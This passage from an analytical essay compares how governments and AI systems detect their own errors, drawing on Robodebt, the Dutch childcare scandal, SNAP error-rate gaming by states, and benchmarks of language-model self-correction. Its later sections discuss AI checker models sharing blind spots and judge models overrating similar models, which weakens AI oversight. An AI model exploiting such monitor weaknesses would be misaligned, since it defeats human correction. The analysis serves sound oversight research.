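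The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the total settlement at A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. Beach (2026) approved it in June 2026 and, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, described Robodebt as a "fiasco in public administration". SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Robodebt had penalised people for not replying to letters, and the settlement also required them to reply to a letter. Anyone who missed the March 2026 deadline gets nothing. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government also planned a law to stop the payments from counting as income.

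The Royal Commission estimated that Robodebt cost A$971 million to run and wind up and saved A$406 million, whereas the budgeted savings were A$4.77 billion. That is a net loss of A$565 million, before the 2025 settlement.

Software played a limited part in causing the error. Averaging is simple arithmetic, and officials had occasionally used it before 2015, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. When the new scheme began in July 2015, staff still ran it by hand but already used averaging far more than before. Automation the next year let the department send far more letters. In 2017 ministers required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but this could not fix the problem, because the official was applying the same unlawful method. The department had detected the error before it raised the first debt, and it denied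 the error for almost five years.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal. Its successor must tell ministers about systemic problems and publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions. Kyrou, a judge, thought these rules would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible, though a department could still delay a ruling by settling the case chosen to test its method.

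### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used a machine-learning model to choose which applications to check. The model gave each application a risk score, and an official examined those with the highest scores without being told why they had scored high. Until 2018 the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

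Under a separate rule, the office reclaimed the entire benefit from selected parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000 and a mother should have paid €1,000. If she could show payments of only €900, she had to repay the full €9,000 because €100 was unaccounted for. The office also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which generally meant they could not repay in affordable instalments.

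Parents complained for years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had wrongly stopped payments to families who used a particular childminding agency, and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of those families. Managers set Palmen's memo aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020.

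The office had a better legal excuse than its counterpart in Australia. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing rule, so parents who appealed usually lost. Politicians had also demanded a tougher approach in 2013, after a gang helped people from Bulgaria claim Dutch benefits fraudulently.

Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed itself and ruled that the law allowed the office to reclaim a proportionate amount. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

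The repair scheme is still running. The state secretary for finance told parliament that it had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, in answers published as Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in all. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

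These payments account for only about €1.7 billion of the money spent. The rest has gone on things such as debts, wider support for families and assessing nearly 70,000 parents. Spending so far comes to about €158,000 per recognised victim, almost four times the average payment. Anyone using the harm formula should therefore include the cost of finding the victims and deciding what each is owed.

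The repair scheme has made many errors of its own. Its quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. When members of parliament asked what this implied about the reliability of the first check, the state secretary gave only the number. Courts have ordered the repair office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the date 14,083 times. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. The government aims to compensate all parents by the end of 2027, but concedes that slow handling of objections could delay this.

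People disagree about how much the model was to blame. In *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice*, Bhardwaj presents the scandal as an example of what AI errors can do, with risk scores feeding into automated demands for repayment. The model does deserve blame for which families came under suspicion, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the office's use of nationality was discriminatory. But a risk score wasn't needed to ruin the families in Palmen's memo, who came to the office's attention when a fraud team investigated their childminding agency.

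If the office had chosen parents at random and kept the all-or-nothing rule, it would still have ruined many families, though fewer of them would have been of foreign origin. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the missing €100, many parents would have faced an unfair check and a small bill. The all-or-nothing rule, which came from how the office and the courts read the law, therefore explains most of the financial damage, and the model helps explain who suffered it.

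The parts also differ in whether the error went undetected. Officials knew how harsh the rule was and regarded it as the law. Managers had a clear warning about the wrongly stopped payments and did not act on it. The discrimination in the model came closest to going undetected, because parents could not see their scores and officials did not know the reasons for them.

### What carries over to learned systems and language models

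Much of what went wrong in these cases could happen with any technology. An agency that uses a language model can still treat silence as an admission of guilt, make people disprove a claim against them, send letters that don't explain the accusation, and correct only the cases that reach a judge. Its managers would have the same reasons to ignore warnings.

Language models also carry the risk that one error will affect many cases, and they may increase it. The damage from averaging was limited to one country's benefits system. If a tax authority, a benefits office and an immigration service all use the same company's language model, a weakness in that model can affect decisions in all three. A new version from the supplier could also introduce a fault even though the agency using it has changed nothing. Unless the agency records which version handled each case, it may not be able to work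 out whom the fault affected.

A language model's errors can be less uniform, because it can fail on one case and succeed on a similar one. Suppose an agency asks a model to read payslips and find what a person earned each fortnight. The model might do this correctly for most employers but sometimes mistake the total for the year so far for the latest fortnight's pay on one company's payslips. Some of that company's workers would then receive false debts, and a few test cases might not reveal the problem. Such errors can look like the scattered mistakes of tired officials even though they have a common cause.

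In an AI system, the fault would also be harder to find by reading the rule. Robodebt's averaging method can be described in one sentence, so lawyers could see that it was legally doubtful before anyone had used it on a large scale. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, which might well have been enough for Robodebt. A learned risk score can't be summed up that way. An expert might spot nationality in a list of inputs, but a model without that input can still pick up much the same information from names or addresses. To discover this, someone has to compare the results for different groups, usually after the system has started to affect people. An agency can publish the instructions it gives a language model, but they don't fully determine how the model will apply them.

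Unlike averaging, a learned model can be trained on its own mistakes as if they were correct decisions. Suppose a model flags 1,000 families and officials wrongly record 400 of them as fraudulent. If the agency retrains the model on those records, it will rate similar families as even more suspicious. A rule like the Dutch one would make this worse, because a mother who lost €9,000 over a missing €100 would appear in the data as a serious case.

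A language model's mistakes are also likely to be harder to repair. When a rule-based program miscalculates debts, the agency can often find every case that used the faulty rule and correct the amount, if it has kept the necessary records. When a language model makes mistakes, the agency may have to decide every file again, as the Dutch are doing. Another model could help by rereading thousands of files in a few days, but it might repeat the mistakes if it has the same weakness as the first.

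A language model could have prevented some of the harm because it can read letters. If the woman who lost her job halfway through the year had written to explain, a model could have checked her letter against her benefit record. But this would have helped her only if the agency had told the model to look for her actual income. If the agency had told it to apply averaging, it might have sent her a clear and courteous letter explaining a debt she did not owe.

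## How well governments recognise their own errors

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal suggest that governments are poor judges of their own mistakes. But courts, journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed both, so they also show that a state can learn about mistakes that one of its departments would rather ignore. Scandals are a poor guide to how often agencies miss errors, since an agency that finds a fault and fixes it quickly rarely makes the news. Better evidence comes from research on how organisations learn and from agencies that routinely measure their own errors.

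### Why agencies fail to learn

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of a 1964 book, the French sociologist Michel Crozier defined a bureaucratic organisation as one that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors". He had studied two French public bodies, a clerical agency and an industrial monopoly, and thought four features kept them from learning.

The first feature was the spread of impersonal rules. They prescribed each person's tasks in detail and tied promotion to examinations and seniority, which protected staff from favouritism but left them unable to respond to anything unforeseen. If a local manager decided the cases that the rules did not cover, her staff would depend on her goodwill again, so these decisions moved up to people whom nobody below could pressure. Under this centralisation, the second feature, people without first-hand knowledge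 of the problem made the decisions for those who had it.

Third, the ranks became isolated from one another. Staff had little to gain from impressing a superior, so they relied on colleagues of the same rank, who defended their own routines and passed little information upwards. Finally, people who controlled events that rule-makers could not predict gained power outside the official hierarchy. In the industrial monopoly these were the maintenance workers, because a machine breakdown stopped production and only they could repair it.

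Together these features form what Crozier called a vicious circle. When a rule fails, the organisation adds more rules, because a new rule is the only remedy that gives nobody personal power. Suppose a benefits office requires three payslips from a cleaner whose employer has never issued any. The clerk sees the problem but can't waive the rule. Head office learns only that more applications are incomplete, and responds by also demanding a letter from the employer. More applicants fail, and the clerks, afraid of being blamed, ask for more detailed instructions.

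Such an organisation changes late and all at once. A problem grows until the people at the top can no longer ignore it, and they impose a reform on every office, including those that never had the problem. Crozier therefore expected long periods of routine separated by short crises. Robodebt fits this pattern, since it ended only when the government faced defeat in court.

Crozier's famous sentence is a definition, so it can't show that most public bodies fit it. He thought that information about errors does lead to corrections in a normal organisation, and he acknowledged that his data were specifically French. His four features are more useful as warning signs. Automation can strengthen the first two, because software applies its rules to everyone and only a distant team can change them. That team may also gain the kind of power the maintenance workers had.

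In *The Self-Evaluating Organization* (1972), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky imagined an agency that constantly checked whether its programmes worked and dropped those that did not. He doubted that many agencies could work this way, because an organisation needs stability and commitment, while an evaluator has to be sceptical and may recommend ending work that colleagues believe in and depend on for their jobs. Rivals can also use an honest evaluation to argue for cutting the agency's budget.

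In *On the Concept of a Self-Correcting Organization* (1973), the American political scientist Martin Landau argued that an agency should treat its policies as hypotheses and look for evidence against them. In an earlier article, he defended duplication and overlap between public bodies, which reformers usually see as waste. If a car has two independent braking systems and each fails in one emergency out of 100, both fail together in one out of 10,000. An appeals tribunal or an inspector can give a government similar protection. But two offices that are separate on an organisation chart provide less protection if they rely on the same database or legal adviser.

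### Errors exposed from outside

A state may be good at finding its mistakes even when an agency avoids criticising itself, because people outside the agency do not share its reasons for keeping quiet. Claimants can sue, auditors can demand the files, and opposition politicians can win votes by revealing what a minister has tried to hide.

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever had a major famine. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and no independent newspaper or opposition party existed to contradict them. Sen also noted that India had avoided famine since independence but had tolerated widespread chronic hunger. This suggests that outside pressure corrects sudden, visible disasters better than steady harm. A small underpayment that a computer repeats every week is closer to steady harm.

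*Cognitive Democracy* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2012) offers a theoretical explanation of why outsiders help. It compares solving a social problem to searching for the highest point in a landscape with many peaks. Someone who can see only the nearby ground may climb a low hill and stop there. People with different experience see different parts of the landscape, so together they can find higher ground. Farrell and Shalizi argue that democracy brings these people into direct contact, while markets connect them mainly through prices, and hierarchies lose much of what people lower down know.

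They add that people need roughly equal power, because those who benefit from a bad arrangement can otherwise block a better one. This condition explains much of the Dutch scandal, in which parents knew for years that the demands were unjust before they could make anyone respond.

Farrell and Shalizi rely partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse groups outperform groups of more capable people who think alike. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem behind this claim was trivial and could not support conclusions about real groups. Other critics of the theory doubt that voters judge governments well. The law professor Ilya Somin argues that people have little reason to study policy because a single vote almost never decides an election. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often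 punish governments for events beyond their control, such as droughts.

These objections weaken the case for elections more than the case for outside scrutiny in general. Australia's governing coalition won two elections while Robodebt was running, and the scheme's victims then stopped it by going to court. A judge or auditor can expose an error that most voters have never heard of, provided someone brings it to them.

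### When a second opinion helps

Outside scrutiny adds a second judgement to the agency's own. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how different ways of combining such judgements affect errors. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if everyone who screens it approves, with what they called a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough.

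The same model applies to benefit claims. Suppose an official approves a good claim with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If two officials judge independently and both must approve, the probability of approval is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a good claim and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a bad one. If one approval is enough, a claim fails only when both officials reject it, so the probability of approval is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 for a good claim and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 for a bad one. The table shows the resulting errors among 1,000 claims, of which 800 are good.

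| | Good claim approved | Bad claim approved | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 0.90 | 0.20 | 80 | 40 |
| Both must approve | 0.81 | 0.04 | 152 | 8 |
| Either can approve | 0.99 | 0.36 | 8 | 72 |

Both ways of adding an official reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Approving a claim if either official approves it gives the fewest errors here, at 80, but would give the most if only half of the claims were good. The agency therefore needs to know roughly how many claims are good and how much harm each kind of error does. Requiring a supervisor to sign every approval works like the second row of the table. An appeal works like the third row, because a claim fails only if both the official and the tribunal reject it, but this helps only people who appeal.

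Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the officials' mistakes are independent. If both simply accept the same AI system's recommendation, the error rates are those of the system alone. Partial reliance also makes the second approval a weaker safeguard against bad claims. Suppose the system is as accurate as one official, and both officials follow it in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest. When both must approve, the chance of granting a bad claim is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, three times as high as with full independence.

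Officials make some of the same mistakes as each other, so having a second official review a decision never brings the full benefit of an independent opinion. But an agency that used one AI system for both first decisions and appeals could lose most of that benefit while appearing to offer claimants two separate hearings.

### How US food assistance measures its errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps about 37 million low-income people in the United States buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, and the states decide who gets them and how much. Each state checks the payments to a random sample of households. Harden, an official from the inspector general's office at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a Senate committee that federal reviewers then re-examine some of those cases to verify the state's findings.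 *USDA: FY25 state payment error rates* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the states review about 50,000 cases a year and federal staff re-examine roughly half of them. Because the cases are chosen at random, the reviews can find errors that nobody has complained about, including overpayments.

USDA (2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, break this down into overpayments worth 9.28% of benefits and underpayments worth 1.33%. The rate adds the two together, so they do not cancel out. Most overpayments went to households that qualified for a smaller amount, and most errors were unintentional. State rates ranged from 2.47% in South Dakota to 23.15% in Alaska.

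SNAP's error rate leaves out small errors, which in fiscal year 2017 meant those of $38 or less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. It also leaves out every family that a state wrongly refused, because reviewers sample only households that received benefits.

USDA measures errors in refusals, terminations and suspensions separately. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 44.5% of these decisions had some fault in fiscal year 2023. Many of the faults concerned letters or deadlines, but in 17% of cases the decision itself was wrong. The overall figure was little better in 2024, at 43.81%, according to the Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). So USDA detects wrongful refusals, but Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that states face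 no comparable penalty for them.

### How states made the error rate look better

USDA used to pay bonuses to states with low or falling SNAP error rates, and could fine those with high ones. This gave states a reason to make fewer errors, but also to find fewer of them. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* (2017) reports that Wisconsin's rate fell from 7.38% in 2008 to 1.1% a year later, after the state hired consultants. The consultants looked for ways to overturn errors reviewers had found or to drop those cases from the sample. They also advised discouraging recipients from cooperating with reviews, since the state could drop a case if the recipient didn't cooperate.

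In a simplified example, reviewers find errors in 70 of 1,000 cases, a rate of 7%. If they drop 40 of those 70 cases and reclassify 20 as correct, 10 errors remain in 960 cases and the rate falls to about 1%, although no family has received a more accurate payment.

In Virginia, some of the staff who checked cases recognised the error and objected, but the people above them refused to admit it. The state later admitted that a manager had pressured and intimidated these staff into using the consultants' methods, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. Employees said the manager had threatened to dismiss them and given them bad performance reviews.

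USDA began investigating the states' figures in 2014. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015) concluded that states had conflicting interests, that federal oversight was inadequate, and that the published error rate was too low. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* acknowledges that USDA found problems with the data in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national rate for 2015. USDA had reported a rate of 3.66% for 2014, and the agriculture secretary had boasted of the programme's accuracy.

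The states had therefore distorted a well-designed measure for about five years, but federal officials eventually caught them and gave up a flattering statistic as a result. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much SNAP's accuracy has changed since 2014, because part of the rise to 10.62% may come from more honest measurement.

### The new penalties

Under a tax and spending law of July 2025, most states with an error rate of at least 6% will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. They will pay 5% if their rate is below 8%, 10% if it is from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. States can use their rate for either fiscal year 2025 or 2026. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that the 2025 rates would cost states roughly $9 billion in the first year.

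Chance could decide whether some states have to pay. Nebraska avoids paying because its rate, 5.90%, is just below the 6% threshold. The national sample averages about 940 cases per agency, and a simple percentage near 6% from a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The SNAP rate is weighted by dollars, so its exact margin will differ, but a gap of a tenth of a point is too small to show that Nebraska is more accurate than a state just above the threshold.

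The law also gives extra time to states with rates of about 13.3% or higher. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may now owe around $100 million. Delaware, at 16%, will pay nothing in the first year.

The arguments for penalties are reasonable, but they support penalising errors in general, while the law mainly penalises errors in payments. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, stresses that improper payments affect low-income households most. A family that received too much usually has to pay it back, even if the state made the mistake. States also had less reason to spend money on accuracy while the federal government paid for all benefits.

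A state can lower its error rate by driving away people whose cases are difficult. Suppose it pays 1,000 households $200 a month each and makes errors worth $20,000, a rate of 10%. The 200 households with irregular earnings account for $14,000 of those errors. The state then demands so much paperwork that 100 of these 200 households give up their benefits. It now pays out $180,000 with errors of $13,000, a rate of 7.2%, and its share of the cost falls from 15% to 5%, even though it has become no better at calculating benefits.

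Bergh and Rosenbaum say that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder to get. About 11% fewer people received benefits in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). The same law also extended work requirements, so the fall does not show how many families lost benefits because a state wanted a lower error rate.

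### States turn to AI

States are now buying AI to find errors before they pay benefits. Michigan's MiCARA tool combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies in a case before the state approves it. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives cases a risk score, and the supplier says it helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments. West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say people still make the decisions.

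Michigan's result looks small compared with the problem. Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimates imply that the state will pay about $3 billion in benefits a year, so $150,000 is about 0.02% of three months' payments. The gain would be larger if those errors would otherwise have continued month after month, but Michigan would need to cut its error rate by almost four percentage points to get below 6%.

Nevada has much more to gain from a small improvement. Its rate was 6.22%, and the same estimates imply benefits of about $1 billion a year. Preventing $130,000 a month in overpayments, about 0.16% of that total, would bring the state most of the way to the threshold and could help it avoid a bill of around $50 million. Even a modest tool can therefore be an excellent investment for the state, whether or not it treats applicants fairly.

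The published results give little evidence about fairness. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026). Nevada says its system has caused no wrongful refusals or delays. To check such a claim, a state would have to review a random sample of the applicants who were refused or gave up after the software flagged them.

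SNAP has an advantage over most programmes that adopt AI because its random reviews can already be used to test the tools. This works only if the reviewers don't use the same software, since they would otherwise miss the same errors.

### Checking draft disability decisions

The US Social Security Administration uses software to check its officials' decisions for errors before issuing them. Someone whose disability claim is rejected can ask for a second look, then a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative judges, and finally a review by the agency's Appeals Council. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called Insight that checks hearing decisions for roughly 30 kinds of quality problem.

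Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from the decision, combines them with the agency's records of the case, and applies fixed rules and machine learning. If a draft relies on a regulation for older workers, for example, the program can compare it with the claimant's date of birth. It does not recommend an outcome, and staff have to look into each warning themselves. Appeals staff have used it since late 2017 and hearing offices since late 2018.

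The program grew out of earlier work on the agency's mistakes. The office that supports the Appeals Council had begun to record why the council and federal courts sent cases back. It used colour-coded charts to see which errors were most common in each place, and found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges and staff had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave the right result. The office published training material on these errors and made hundreds of changes to its procedural manual.

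Crozier would have recognised the decision to write more detailed rules, but here the people rewriting them had evidence from individual cases and knew which instructions their colleagues had misunderstood.

The evidence that Insight works is favourable but limited. In a voluntary trial in 2017, it did not slow casework, and a large majority of survey respondents found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. In SSA's internal studies, its use was associated with better drafts and faster processing. Volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues, though, and Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that there has been little formal evaluation of whether Insight makes decisions more accurate or reduces the number sent back. Two of the four researchers, Kurt Glaze and Gerald Ray, had worked on these reforms at the agency, so they know them well but also have an interest in how they are judged.

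Insight also works mainly from the written decision. It can detect that a judge has left out a required finding, but may not detect that nobody requested a crucial hospital record. SSA's records of returned cases, like other appeals data, reveal few of the wrongful grants, while SNAP's main error rate leaves out wrongful refusals. To find both kinds of error, an agency has to sample both approvals and refusals.

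Catching an error in a draft is especially valuable where appeals are slow. Between 2008 and 2019, most SSA claimants who appealed waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 people died before receiving a final decision.

### What makes recognition more likely

To detect its errors, an agency needs both data and people who can interpret it. The US Social Security Administration's appeals office recruited lawyers who also knew statistics or computer science and had them decide cases, so the people analysing errors understood what a correct decision looked like. An agency that leaves the analysis to an outside supplier may receive accurate charts that neither its own staff nor the supplier's can interpret.

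Whether people admit an error depends largely on the consequences they face for doing so. The Social Security Administration's appeals office made errors easier to admit by keeping its early projects quiet. After the agency turned down its requests for staff, the office raised productivity in its ordinary work and used the time saved to experiment, without promising results to anyone. This worked, but other agencies can't count on having managers who will take such risks.

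Aviation has a more dependable arrangement. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that they report promptly. A benefits agency could likewise protect staff who report errors and save its harshest penalties for those who hide them. SNAP's new penalties depend on the number of errors a state reports, so honest reporting costs the state more money. Independent federal checks are therefore more important than they were when states had only bonuses and smaller fines at stake.

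Correction also takes money and time. States with SNAP error rates of 6% or more must submit a plan to address the causes. But new staff often need a year or more to master the rules, and new software can take several years to buy, test and introduce. In October 2026 the federal government cut its share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, so states have less help paying for improvements just as errors become more expensive.

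The American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), which represents state agencies, surveyed 39 states, and four said they might have to suspend or leave SNAP if they could not absorb the new costs. A state that left would no longer issue SNAP benefits, so it would have no payment errors to report.

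## How well AI systems recognise their own errors, and whether they are worse at it than governments

An AI system has no career to protect and no bonus that depends on a low error rate, so it lacks the motives that led officials to hide the faults in Robodebt and in Virginia's food-assistance figures. But it can flag a mistake only if it has information that points to one, and often it doesn't.

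### Five ways to flag an error

Suppose an agency uses a language model to read payslips and work out what each claimant earned. The agency can check the results in five ways.

| Check | How it works | A mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model gives a probability that its answer is right | A blurred figure that could be a 1 or a 7 |
| Declining to answer | The model passes a case to an official if its confidence is too low | A payslip with a missing page |
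| Second pass | The model rereads the file and its own answer | A slip in addition |
| Second model | Another model decides the case or reviews the answer | A column that the first model misread |
| Alarm for unfamiliar inputs | A program measures how far the file differs from those used to train or test the system | A payslip with a layout the system has never met |

If a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, it can avoid many errors by declining to answer a small share of cases and leaving them to officials. Suppose the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them are in the 100 cases where it is least confident. If officials decide those 100 correctly, 20 errors remain. The model was confident about all 20, so the agency would have to send officials many more cases to find them.

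All five checks work badly when the fault lies in the data, the rule or the goal. If an employer has reported a part-time worker's wages twice, the model can read the record correctly and still get her income wrong. Running the model again, or using a second model, will produce the same figure. The alarm for unfamiliar inputs might detect an absurd wage, but a doubled part-time wage looks like an ordinary full-time one.

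A faulty rule is just as hard to catch this way. If the agency has told the model to average income over the year, as Robodebt did, each check will confirm that the model averaged correctly. A language model might well spot the problem if the agency gave it the legislation and asked whether averaging was lawful, but someone has to think of asking, and checking the calculations won't prompt them to.

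High confidence can be misleading when a model has a faulty goal. If a fraud model has learned from investigators who often mislabelled honest families, 95% confidence that a family committed fraud means only that those investigators would very probably agree, and the family may still be honest.

Developers train statistical models to do well on average, at the expense of rare situations, and a model may give no signal when it is dealing with one, according to an essay on AI and bureaucracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Researchers are working on better measures of uncertainty, but a file can look familiar as a whole and still contain one decisive new detail, such as a door between two flats.

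### When the checker has the same blind spots

The most popular of these checks is to have a second model review the first model's decisions, and its value depends almost entirely on how different the two models' mistakes are. If the first model gets 5% of decisions wrong and the second misses a fifth of those errors, 1% of decisions are still wrong after the agency corrects the others. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first and misses four fifths of the errors, 4% are still wrong.

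In 100,000 decisions, 5,000 of them wrong, the independent checker would leave 1,000 errors and the similar one 4,000. If both also wrongly object to 2% of the 95,000 correct decisions, each raises 1,900 false alarms. About two thirds of the independent checker's 5,900 objections would then be justified, compared with about a third of the similar checker's 2,900, so officials would have good reason to start ignoring the similar one.

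An agency that doesn't know the right answers can easily choose the wrong checker. A checker similar to the first model agrees with it in 97.1% of cases, and an independent checker agrees in 94.1%. A manager who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy would prefer the similar checker, which finds a quarter as many errors as the independent one.

A faulty rule limits how many errors even a good checker can catch. If 5% of decisions are wrong, and 2 of those 5 percentage points come from an unlawful instruction that both models follow, a checker that catches four fifths of the other errors still leaves 2.6% of decisions wrong.

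### Consistency and doubt

An agency can also look for errors by running the same case several times or wording it differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in 136 families of four similar ones, and each model answered every question six times. The paper then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model from Google, scored lowest, at 18.6%.

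The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which required 16 correct answers in a row. If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would meet that standard only about 61% of the time. The much higher actual figure shows that mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

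This limits what an agency can learn by running a case several times. If the answers differ, the agency knows that something is wrong, but matching answers may only mean that the model is making the same mistake each time.

Rewording the case may be a better check. Among the 12 best models, in 61 to 85% of the families of four similar questions with any mistake, the model got only one question wrong, so failing one question was a weak sign that it would fail the others. But some variants had different correct answers, so the exam didn't directly test whether rewording a case exposes errors. An agency also can't infer much from a few successful test cases, because the model may fail on a very similar one.

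In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Similar mistakes are the ones that matter most in unusual benefits claims, where a model could read an odd application as the common one it most resembles.

Expressions of doubt do not help much yet either. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. By its count, Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second model produced lower figures for all three, but in the same order. Models declined to give any definite answer in only 4% of the responses marked wrong. The researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right. If a model hedges just as often on its correct answers, its hedging does not help people decide which cases to check.

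The exam overstates how often models fail in general, because the researchers kept only questions that had already defeated at least one model.

### Can a model correct itself?

Early results were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could correct their own answers without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review, because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

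*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) suggested that models have the ability to correct their own errors but often fail to use it. Tsui placed identical errors either in a model's own answer or in a message from the user. The 14 models tested were much worse at correcting errors that appeared to be their own, and Tsui put the average size of this blind spot at 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty answer reduced it by 89.3%.

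Both findings are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which lets them check and revise their work. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on tasks that depended on seeing what was in an image.

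The pattern is what one would expect if all the extra reasoning were self-checking, though some of it is not. A model can find a slip in a calculation by going over it again, but if it has misread the picture, more reasoning from the wrong facts does little good. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers in the exam. Agencies that give a model scanned forms and handwritten letters should therefore worry more about misreading than about faulty reasoning.

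Models are good at checking answers when they have the correct ones to compare with, but an agency deciding new claims has no answer key. Kelly and colleagues had a language model grade the exam against a key, and when a second model from another company reviewed the answers marked wrong, it rated only 3% of them as possibly defensible.

### Errors that models share

Different companies' models learn from much of the same text, so they may be less independent than two officials from different offices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, chance alone would produce about 33%. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

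In one family of spatial reasoning questions in the 2026 exam, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three variants together produced 11. In families where at least three models failed, the worst variant accounted for 61% of the wrong answers on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed a random one.

Models also tend to overrate work that resembles their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to theirs.

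People and models seem to differ more in their errors than models do from one another. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among people's best tasks, but the models struggled with it. Across 19 types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Agencies that want an independent check therefore have some reason to prefer a person to a second model, at least for reading documents, if the person actually looks at the original.

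### Agents that leave problems to others

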